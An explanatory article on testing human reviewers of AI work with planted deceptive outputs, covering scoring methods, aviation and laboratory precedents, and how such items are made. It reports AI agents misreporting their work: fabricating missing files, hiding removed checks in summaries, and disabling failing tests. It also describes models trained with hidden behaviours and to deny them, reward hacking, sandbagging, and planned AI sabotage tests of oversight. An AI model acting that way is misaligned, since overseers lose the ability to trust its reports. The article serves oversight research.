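# Using simulated deceptive AI outputs to train and certify human reviewers

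## What is an exercise with simulated AI deception?

An exercise with simulated AI deception shows a person who checks AI-made work some outputs built to mislead, and records whether the person notices. People who approve an AI system's code, answers or images all day rarely meet a confirmed case of deception, so without such exercises they get little practice at spotting it and their employers have little chance to see how they would cope. Few studies have tested these reviewers directly, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related areas such as airport baggage screening and simulated phishing emails.

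For example, an engineer at a software company might decide whether code written by an AI agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own) goes into the product. In an exercise, the engineer receives ten code changes, each with a short summary attributed to the agent. Eight are sound. The ninth removes the check that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords, but its summary mentions only "simpler login handling". The tenth's summary says "all tests pass", which is true only because the change switches off the one test that would have failed. The people running the exercise created both flaws and wrote both summaries, so they know the right verdict on all ten changes.

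The engineer is a reviewer, meaning someone whose job includes deciding whether an AI output is acceptable, wrong or deceptive. The two doctored changes are called planted items, and the eight sound ones are called clean items. Without the clean items, a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

The login example is invented, but misleading summaries also occur in real projects. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents and found 406, or 1.7%, whose descriptions matched the code badly. This figure is rough, because the automatic score used to produce it found only about 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. They also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% described changes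 that the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes, as in the login example. A mismatch does not prove deception, since 18.8% of the classified cases were just placeholder or boilerplate text. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly described changes, against 80.0% of the others, but the study does not show whether they had spotted the mismatch or disliked the code.

### Wrong outputs and deceptive outputs

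If the agent writes a loop that stops one step too early and the summary describes the loop as written, the output is wrong but doesn't steer the reviewer away from the mistake. The login change is different, because a reviewer who trusts the summary will look in the wrong place or not look at all.

It is harder to draw this line for real agents, since nobody can easily establish what a model intends. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, get around the problem with a definition that needs no malicious intent. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did, and R the final report that the user receives. A function Φ returns 1 if the goal appears achieved and 0 if it does not. Deception occurs when

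Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

that is, when the report shows success and the record shows failure. The user normally sees only the report.

To see how often this happens, Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with ordinary obstacles, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. Some agents made up the missing file, saved it and presented it as a successful download. When the file reader was broken, GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% of cases, the lowest share of any model tested, while Kimi-k2 did so in 97.5%. An agent that made up a file counted as honest if it told the user it had done so.

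Taken literally, the formula is too broad. It includes an agent that reports the job done when its code has a bug that nothing in its work has revealed. The experiments mostly avoid this problem because a failed tool call left an error message in the agent's own record. The formula can also be too narrow. A change that does everything the user asked but also opens a back door counts as a success on both sides, unless the goal explicitly excludes back doors.

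Most of this difficulty goes away in an exercise, because a person has designed the item and knows its purpose. A simulated deceptive output is one that someone made to lead a reviewer to a false belief, whether a human or a model wrote the text. The distinction between deception and honest error still matters for the reviewer's work. The engineer finds the faulty loop by comparing the code with what it ought to do, but finding the missing login check also requires comparing the summary with the code. An exercise made up only of honest bugs gives no practice in the second comparison.

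### Practice, live checks and tests

The same ten code changes could serve as practice, as a check during ordinary work or as an examination. People often treat these uses as the same, but each needs a different setup and supports different conclusions.

During practice with feedback, a trainer tells the reviewer after each verdict whether it was right and points to the line that revealed the deception. There is no penalty for mistakes, and the score hardly matters. The trainer can start with crude examples, repeat the ones that caused trouble, and exaggerate a clue until the reviewer sees it.

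A live check mixes planted items into real work without telling the reviewer which they are. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts stored images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes something similar for people who oversee AI agents. It calls the planted errors "canaries" and suggests that a missed canary could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. It lists training in critical evaluation separately. It is a position paper, so it gives reasons for the design but does not test it. It also acknowledges drawbacks. Such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and the data can end up in performance evaluations. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Reviewers whose jobs depend on canaries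 have a reason to learn what canaries look like, which is a different skill from noticing real deception. Someone also has to remove each planted error before it reaches customers.

A pass-or-fail test has a cut-off score and a consequence, such as permission to approve code alone. Its items must be new to the candidate, so it can't include any that a trainer has already explained in practice. The test must also be reliable and support valid conclusions. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people when it is repeated with different items. Validity is how far evidence and theory support the conclusions drawn from the scores for a particular use, a definition Shepard (2016) takes from the US professional standards for testing.

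A missed item therefore means different things in the three settings. In a practice session, it can be used in a lesson. In live work, it may reflect fatigue, and a break makes sense only if fatigue is the likely cause. In an examination, it is evidence of the reviewer's ability. If an employer collects live-check results to schedule breaks and later uses them to decide who keeps a licence, the employer is drawing a conclusion that the data were not gathered to support.

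### How to score a reviewer

All three uses produce the same raw counts. The hit rate is the share of deceptive or faulty items the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. Either figure alone is nearly useless, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at spotting deception from a general tendency to be suspicious. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory in detail, and researchers have applied it to lie detection and industrial inspection. The theory assumes that each item seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Deceptive items seem more suspicious on average, but the ranges for deceptive and honest items overlap because some honest code looks odd and some doctored code looks fine. The reviewer flags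 any item whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms, and the only way to get more hits with fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap.

Two numbers follow from this. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, locates the threshold relative to the neutral point where the two spreads cross:

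d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell deceptive items from sound ones. A negative c means that the reviewer is generally inclined to flag items, and a positive c means that the reviewer is generally inclined to accept them.

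Suppose a company compares its reviewers' results before and after training them. For contrast, the last row of the table shows what a real gain in skill could look like.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After training | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| A real gain in skill | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Detection rose by ten points because the reviewers became more suspicious. They got no better at telling deceptive items from honest ones, and d′ stayed near 1.7. When two items in ten are deceptive, the share of correct verdicts falls from 80% to 70%, a drop that a company would miss if it counted only hits.

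When deception is rare, training adds more false alarms for each extra flaw caught. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are deceptive or faulty. If it is 2%, then 1,000 code changes contain 20 bad ones. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the trained reviewers catch 18 of them, up from 16 before training, and wrongly flag 343 sound changes, up from 196. The extra false alarms may be acceptable where a single missed flaw could be disastrous. But if the company only wants reviewers to be more suspicious, it could try telling them to be stricter, which costs less than a course.

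A similar pattern has appeared among police. In *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 49 law enforcement investigators watched taped interviews and judged whether each suspect was lying. Those with more training and experience were no better at telling lies from truth, but they were more likely to judge that a suspect was lying. The study measured past training by questionnaire rather than assigning investigators to a course, so other differences between them could explain the result. The setting also differs from code review, because an investigator watching a tape can use the suspect's face and voice but has no code to check the suspect's story against.

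d′ is free of response bias only if both spreads are normal and equally wide. This can't be checked from yes-or-no verdicts alone, but it can if reviewers also say how confident they are in each verdict. The formula also fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The ten-change exercise has only two planted items, so the engineer's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Standard corrections, such as adding half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one trial to each total, avoid the infinite values but add no information about the engineer.

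### Why researchers doubt untrained review

One reason for doubt is that the job itself makes careful checking difficult. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more material than an overseer can read carefully, that repeated approval requests wear down attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that checking requires. Another reason is that experts have done badly when researchers showed them fabricated material.

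The best-known result of this kind in computer security is that professionals judged fake threat reports genuine about as often as authentic ones. Threat reports describe attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, and security analysts rely on them to decide what to defend. The result comes from a small experiment in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about poisoning automated defence systems. The researchers further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on threat reports, then gave it the first sentence of a genuine report and had it write the rest. One fake described a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group as Russian.

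Ten professionals, with an average of 15 years of experience, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 generated texts as true or fake. In 280 judgments of each kind, they called the fakes true 220 times (79%) and the genuine texts true 206 times (74%). Overall, 47.5% of their judgments were correct, slightly worse than chance. The paper also reports an accuracy of 36.8%, which appears to be a mistake because it divides the 206 correct judgments of genuine texts by all 560 judgments and leaves out the fakes correctly identified.

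The group flagged 21% of the fakes and 26% of the genuine reports. In signal-detection terms, that is a d′ of about −0.16, which is best read as zero with only ten people, and a c of about +0.7, a strong bias towards accepting reports. Making these analysts more suspicious would have raised their hit and false-alarm rates by about the same amount.

Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, got a similar result with a newer generator. Their 21 participants, ten professionals and eleven students, sorted 50 real and 50 generated threat texts and were right 49.95% of the time. They flagged about 43% of each kind, so d′ was again near zero. But two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the same texts with 87% and 85% accuracy, so the texts did contain usable differences.

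Neither experiment closely matches the task of reviewing AI outputs. Ranade and colleagues barred their participants from using search engines, and a quick search would probably have exposed the misplaced hacking group. An engineer with a doubtful code change, by contrast, can open the code and run the tests. Pietrzak and colleagues asked who had written each text, which a reviewer of AI outputs already knows. Still, the two studies give good reason to doubt that expertise and careful reading are enough when the reader has nothing to check the text against.

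## Where are reviewers already tested with planted fakes?

Airports and clinical laboratories already test working inspectors with items whose correct answers the testers know. Many employers also send staff simulated phishing emails, but those test how people handle their own email, not how they inspect other people's work. Several papers in 2026 proposed testing reviewers of AI agents with planted items, but AI companies have not yet published results from any such test.

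### How threat image projection works

An airport that uses threat image projection needs a library of X-ray pictures of weapons. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. More than half the images showed improvised bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared from four angles, so a library held only about 250 different objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

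The software chooses each fake weapon and its position in the bag at random. Airports usually insert fakes into 1% to 4% of bags, and the airport in the study inserted them into 2.9%. Its screeners knew that the system was monitoring them but got no warning before a fake appeared. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids such warnings.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If the bag contains a fake and the screener doesn't press the button within a set time, the software displays a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat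 image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Under the EU regulation, the message must appear with the missed image and stay on screen until the screener clears it, so the screener can see what the weapon looked like.

Screeners log in with a personal ID so the software can store each person's results. The European Commission's 2015 regulation requires systems to be able to keep these results for at least 12 months. Airports usually turn them into a hit rate. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Airports that do this are using a live check as a kind of examination.

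The airport in the study collected 1,199,838 responses from 728 screeners over four years, or about 1,650 per screener. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, that implies roughly 41 million inspected bags. Even with this much data, how well the scores measure a screener depends partly on how difficult the images are.

These systems are much worse at measuring false alarms in cabin baggage. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that if a screener finds a real gun, the software records an alarm on a bag with no fake in it, just as it would if the screener had mistaken a hairdryer for a threat. It also keeps no record of the harmless bags that the screener correctly let through. Among the 333 cabin screeners they studied, the estimated rate of alarms without a fake ranged from 0% to 19%. Some screeners were therefore much more likely to raise an alarm than others, which could partly explain a high hit rate.

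Checked baggage allows a better design because screeners often sit where they can't see the suitcases, so the software can show them a stored picture of an entire bag that isn't on the belt. In the system Hofer and Schwaninger studied, experts had combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty, and the library also contained every bag without its bomb. Half of the planted pictures showed bags without bombs, so the airport could count false alarms properly.

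A company that tests code reviewers has to make a similar choice. If it adds a flaw to a real code change, it can't assume the reviewer's other objections are false alarms, because the change may contain real bugs. It can avoid this by inventing the whole change and checking it beforehand, but an engineer who knows the project may wonder why anyone wanted it. The company also has to remove what it planted afterwards, which airports don't, because their fake gun exists only on a screen.

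### From a training aid to a licence

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began installing the system at large airports in 2000. A June 2000 news report in Route Fifty, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, describes a plan for 1,200 machines at 454 airports by the end of 2002. The idea was about ten years old, but ordinary computers had only recently become fast enough. The FAA required each system to hold at least 350 threat images. When a screener missed one, the machine stopped the conveyor belt and signaled the screener to search the bag.

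The FAA had planned to use the results to help set performance standards for screeners, but an official at the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said delays had made that unlikely. The FAA was also still working out whether the fakes were realistic enough. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) described a plan to compare screeners' hits and false alarms on real threats, inserted weapons and whole-bag images. The plan dates from the year of the roll-out, so airports began collecting scores at about the time researchers were preparing to check what the scores meant.

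In the EU, screeners need more than good projection scores to keep their jobs. The current rules on certification are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and have applied since 1 January 2026. A new X-ray screener must pass three assessments:

- a theory test or panel interview
- a practical test of the skills the job requires
- a standardised image test, with pictures of varying difficulty that cover every relevant category of prohibited item

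To recertify, screeners repeat the theory assessment and the image test. An evaluation of their performance at work can replace the practical test, and each national authority decides what the evaluation involves. An authority could plausibly include projection scores, although the certification rules don't mention them. A screener who fails to recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the right to do the work.

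The rules also require any outside body that certifies screeners for the authority to be independent of the companies that employ the screeners and the instructors who train them. As an exception, a certified instructor may run the practical test if the authority approves the test, evaluates the results and carries out regular checks. The published rules give no pass mark or minimum number of images, so they are a better guide to organising a certificate for AI reviewers than to deciding how hard the test should be.

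### Known samples in clinical laboratories

US clinical laboratories must take part in proficiency testing. An outside programme sends them samples and withholds the correct results. The laboratories test these samples alongside patients' samples and report their results, and poor performance can lead to sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a precedent for testing the people who review AI agents.

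The federal rules require laboratories to use their regular staff and methods for these samples. But the staff generally know which samples came from the testing programme, though not the answers, so the test reveals less about everyday carelessness than a hidden weapon does. It also mostly measures the whole laboratory, including its machines and chemicals, so a low score need not mean that any particular person made a mistake.

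Cervical smear screening in the US is a closer parallel. Federal rules require everyone who examines the smears under a microscope to take an individual test every year, normally on ten slides with a pass mark of 90%. Like reviewers of AI outputs, they have to find a rare problem among mostly normal material, but diseased cells aren't designed to mislead them.

### What AI companies have published about human review

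Pistillo and colleagues work mainly at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In their November 2026 report, they estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading AI companies. AI monitors examine most of the rest.

The estimate comes from the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work sessions reached a human reviewer. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 session transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says monitors flag one or two per thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million a week. That would put the share people review at 0.0001% or less. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

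These percentages cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code before accepting it. A low share means that a great deal depends on a few human judgments, and outsiders can't tell how good those judgments are. It doesn't necessarily mean the review is bad, because an accurate monitor would leave people with little to read.

Pistillo and colleagues say that no test of these human reviewers has "yet been run or publicly shared". Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The automated monitors have had more scrutiny, including tests at both companies in which Apollo planted failures of varying severity in records of real agent activity.

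### Proposals for testing the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report a miss rate to the US government. A company would plant flaws, such as code changes with a back door, throughout its agents' activity and measure the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. This would show how well the whole system works, including any activity the monitors don't cover.

A company would learn much less about its reviewers from this measure. Suppose two companies each plant 100 flaws. At the first, the monitors catch 95 and the people catch none of the other five. At the second, the monitors catch only 50 and the people find 45 of the rest. Both companies report a miss rate of 5%, but only the second has shown that its reviewers can find flaws the monitors missed. Read literally, the measure would also count a flaw as caught if a monitor flagged it and a person then wrongly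 dismissed the warning. To judge its reviewers, a company should separately report their hit rate on the planted flaws that reach them and their false-alarm rate on clean items.

The small amount of human review also makes it hard to test individual reviewers. If 2.9% of Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews were planted items, as at the European airport, the whole team would see one or two a week, or about 75 a year. That may be enough to reveal a serious weakness in the team, but not to learn much about any one reviewer. A company could plant more, but reviewers might then start to expect them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how much people detect in real work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

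Pistillo and colleagues also propose testing the senior staff who approve major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. AI agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report the share that staff overrode. In support, they cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't say how often people chose that option without the agent's influence, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the agents swayed them. A company would also need to include sound proposals in the test. Decisions this large are presumably rare, so planted proposals could be hard to disguise.

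An earlier proposal uses an AI saboteur instead of a planted flaw. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert back doors or manipulate test results, then measuring how often the company's oversight catches it. They would run the test in an isolated copy of the company's systems. This prevents real damage but makes the test less realistic and more work to set up.

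In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes tracking each reviewer's seeded-fault catch rate, the share of planted flaws they catch during ordinary work. Reviewers would also take periodic tests without AI assistance, to show whether they could still do the job themselves. The seeded faults resemble the "canaries" that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Like Apollo's measure, the catch rate leaves out false alarms.

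Another of Ghanem's indicators partly fills that gap by comparing the reviewer's override rate with the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who never overrules it isn't really reviewing. One who overrules it 30% of the time rejects sound work in at least 25 of every 100 cases.

Ghanem also offers a way to check whether planted flaws are a fair substitute for the AI's own mistakes:

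ρ = (share of the AI's own flaws that the reviewer misses) ÷ (share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses)

If a reviewer misses 20% of the flaws that colleagues planted but 40% of those that the AI produced, ρ is 2, and the planted flaws make the reviewer's miss rate look half as high as it is. To calculate ρ, a company needs a more thorough check that can identify the flawed AI outputs the reviewer missed. Ghanem's paper reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows what values of ρ to expect for human reviewers.

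### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that competent people oversee high-risk AI systems but does not require that their competence be tested. "High-risk" covers uses the law lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mainly requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it adequately. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

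Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets an examination or a minimum detection rate, whereas the aviation rules specify an image test. An employer could use planted items to show that its overseers are competent, but it could also try to rely on a training record.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Writing ordinary software is not one of the listed uses, so an engineer who reviews a coding agent's login changes would usually fall outside both articles even after those dates.

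## How are the deceptive outputs made and labelled?

An organisation can get planted items by paying people to put errors into sound work, having an AI model put them in, collecting outputs from a model it has told or trained to mislead, or reusing real incidents. Each item also needs a label that records whether it is sound, wrong or deceptive. If the label is wrong, a reviewer who judges the item correctly loses a mark.

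| Source | Main cost | How sure is the label? | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by people | Skilled time for every item | High for the planted error, lower for the rest of the item | Mistakes that people wouldn't think of making |
| Errors planted by a model | Checking, since the edits themselves are cheap | Good only if someone confirms that each edit is an error | Faults spread across a whole piece of work |
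| A model told or trained to mislead | Little for instructions, a lot for training | Often clear that the output is false, rarely clear why | Deception that nobody asked for |
| Recorded incidents | Finding and investigating cases | As good as the investigation | Whatever nobody noticed |

### Errors planted by people

OpenAI used this method to train a critic, a model that points out errors in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that ordinary ChatGPT answers made poor training material because many contained no serious error, and contractors struggled to judge whether a critic's more obscure complaints were right.

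Contractors edited the answers to add subtle bugs. For each bug they wrote an explanation, worded as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also tested whether an AI critic could find the bug, aiming for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the critics.

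The paper gives no cost per bug, but the work needs skilled people. The contractors who reviewed the study's code reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Even so, they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did.

The label on a planted bug is fairly reliable, because the person who made the bug recorded where it is and what it does. Clean items are harder to label, because one person's approval is weak evidence that an item is clean. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially, compared with 6% when a second contractor reviewed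 answers rated flawless without a critic's help. The 24% isn't the error rate for all answers rated flawless, because it covers only those in which the critic reported a problem.

The planted bugs were also more severe on average and harder to find than the bugs in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since the ordinary bugs were all ones that somebody had already caught. The code was short, and no bug spanned several files.

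Editing may also leave traces, so that reviewers learn to spot tampering instead of bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained other models to tell edited code from untouched code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. This suggests the edits left no obvious traces, though the larger models could have succeeded by noticing traces or by finding the bugs themselves.

OpenAI later judged this research unsuitable for practical use, saying it was designed for simpler tasks (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Its newer AI reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, which helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Human reviewers in an exercise should likewise have the same access they have at work. Otherwise they may miss a flaw only because they had no way to look for it.

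### Errors planted by a model

Two benchmarks from November 2026 show how to plant errors in larger numbers. Both test AI systems that review scientific papers, so their scores are weak evidence about human reviewers, but test material for people can be built the same way.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, started with 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. They had an AI model read each paper's source text and propose small edits that introduced errors of four types at three levels of severity. These are some of the errors in the astrophysics papers:

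| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The abstract gives 0.35 where the body has 0.34 | The abstract gives −5.1 where the body has −1.5 | 40% of the models are ruled out and the "remaining" 75% are acceptable |
| Citations | A detail about the cited method disappears | Observations become simulations | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A mass is added to numbers that have no units |
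| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | An expanding phase becomes a contracting one | The abstract contradicts the body about the method's cost |

Each paper exists in four copies. One is clean, and each of the other three contains one error of every type. Across those three copies, each type appears once at each severity. That makes 12 errors for every paper except one, which had too few equations for the mathematical errors, and 357 errors in total.

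Most AI reviewers found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so the severity levels reflect how hard errors are to find, at least for AI. But the levels are only comparable within a type of error. A misspelt word and a wrong sign in an equation both count as subtle, though they are unlikely to be equally hard to find or equally harmful.

A program accepted each edit only if the original passage occurred exactly once, the new text was different, the citation markers were intact and the paper still compiled. These checks catch botched edits, but they can't establish that the new text is wrong or that a reader could detect the error. In one subtle item, a count of 47,279 galaxies in a table became 47,269. The benchmark's note on this item cites only the abstract's total of about 290,000, which is too rough to expose a difference of ten. A reviewer who misses such an item may have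 had no way to detect the error.

The clean copies are used to count false alarms but, like real code changes, they may contain mistakes that nobody planted. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore used AI judges and automatic calculations to sort the objections to clean copies into real problems, false alarms and unclear cases. Their false-positive rate, the share of a system's objections that were clearly wrong, was below 10% for most systems. A human reviewer's false-alarm rate is different because it counts items rather than objections. A reviewer who makes nine fair points and one wrong one about every clean paper scores 10% on the first measure, but 100% on the second if one wrong objection is enough to reject a paper.

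Planted errors are also much easier to score consistently. AI judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a list of the planted errors and decided which ones a review had found, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had no list and decided whether a general objection to a clean copy was fair. For a single paper, one of the researchers also made the list-based decisions without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with them on 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges had given credit for an error that the researcher thought the review had missed.

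The other benchmark is smaller and less thoroughly checked, but it shows how hard it can be to set the right difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with the AI model Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error. The first set was so easy that the AI reviewers quickly reached the maximum score.

Litvak made harder items by deleting text. Litvak cut the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome, and the statements in another about preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. In the final set, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all deletions.

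Deletions suit code review, where a missing safety check leaves nothing on the screen that looks odd. But their labels need more support than those for false numbers, which contradict other information, because a missing sentence is an error only if some standard requires it. Litvak checked only a sample of the 100 errors, so some of the seven may have been poor items, not just hard ones. The benchmark also didn't measure false alarms.

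Litvak published the papers and the answers, arguing that anyone can make a new set from ten other papers. Publishing them spoils them for future tests, but that is a reasonable trade when a model does much of the writing. Having people confirm the labels is still expensive, and it must be repeated for each new set.

### Models told or trained to mislead

A designer can also ask a model to write a misleading answer, which takes almost no work, while training a model to mislead takes far more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour would fit a code-review exercise well. When faced with an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that only works for the known tests and presents it as a complete solution.

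For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every version not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. A finished model can produce as many outputs as a designer wants, but the designer still has to label each one, because the model doesn't show the behaviour every time.

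Some trained models may not show the intended behaviour clearly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every version showed its behaviour more often than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller models from the same collection met criteria, set in advance, for showing it clearly. It is therefore unsafe to label an output deceptive just because the model was trained to deceive. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may make a model easier to investigate than one whose bad behaviour developed in some other way. The original model may also have faults that nobody planted.

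In March 2025, Anthropic tested human investigators with a specially trained model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another exercise they mention, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

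In exercises like these, the test item is an entire model, and the investigators have to work out what is wrong with it, which is more like a criminal investigation than approving a code change. A team can't repeat the test once it has learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic tested four teams on only one model, so its result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but not how well any one investigator would do with another model.

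### Recorded incidents

Using real cases saves the work of inventing them, but someone has to find them and establish what happened. The misleading pull requests that Gong and colleagues collected would be a good starting point for a code-review exercise. A person would have to read each case first, because the cases were selected using only a rough automatic score.

A collection of known incidents also leaves out everything that got past the people who compiled it. Trębacz and colleagues tested their AI code reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, so the test couldn't show whether it was right when it reported something new. A human reviewer who spots an unrecorded flaw in an old incident would have the same problem, and might be marked down for it. Reviewers could probably learn most from the cases missing from the collection.

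Automatic tests can partly fill this gap. McAleese and colleagues had a model attempt difficult programming problems many times and ran the results through a set of tests. They then paired a solution that passed with one that failed and gave contractors 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. With enough attempts, the researchers could find pairs in which people struggled to identify the correct solution. The test results supplied the labels, so nobody had to plant errors. The method only works for faults that the tests can detect, and it doesn't supply a misleading explanation to go with them.

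### How do you know it was deception?

Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed when two failed. Anyone can show that the report is false by running the tests. Calling it strategic deception also requires knowing that the agent believed the two tests had failed and wrote the report to make someone think they had passed.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers testing automated deception detectors don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They point out that people can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs and aims are both unclear, so the same behaviour fits several explanations.

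A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be reacting to the name by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit rather than trying to change the owner's mind. Researchers can test models similarly by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

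The model may also be role-playing. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought there was anyone to deceive.

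The instructions may instead have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, its answer was false but not a lie.

A model's written reasoning can settle some cases, because a stated plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception. But if designers label every other case honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model didn't write out. Training a model to hold a particular belief doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it. If they also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't check just by asking.

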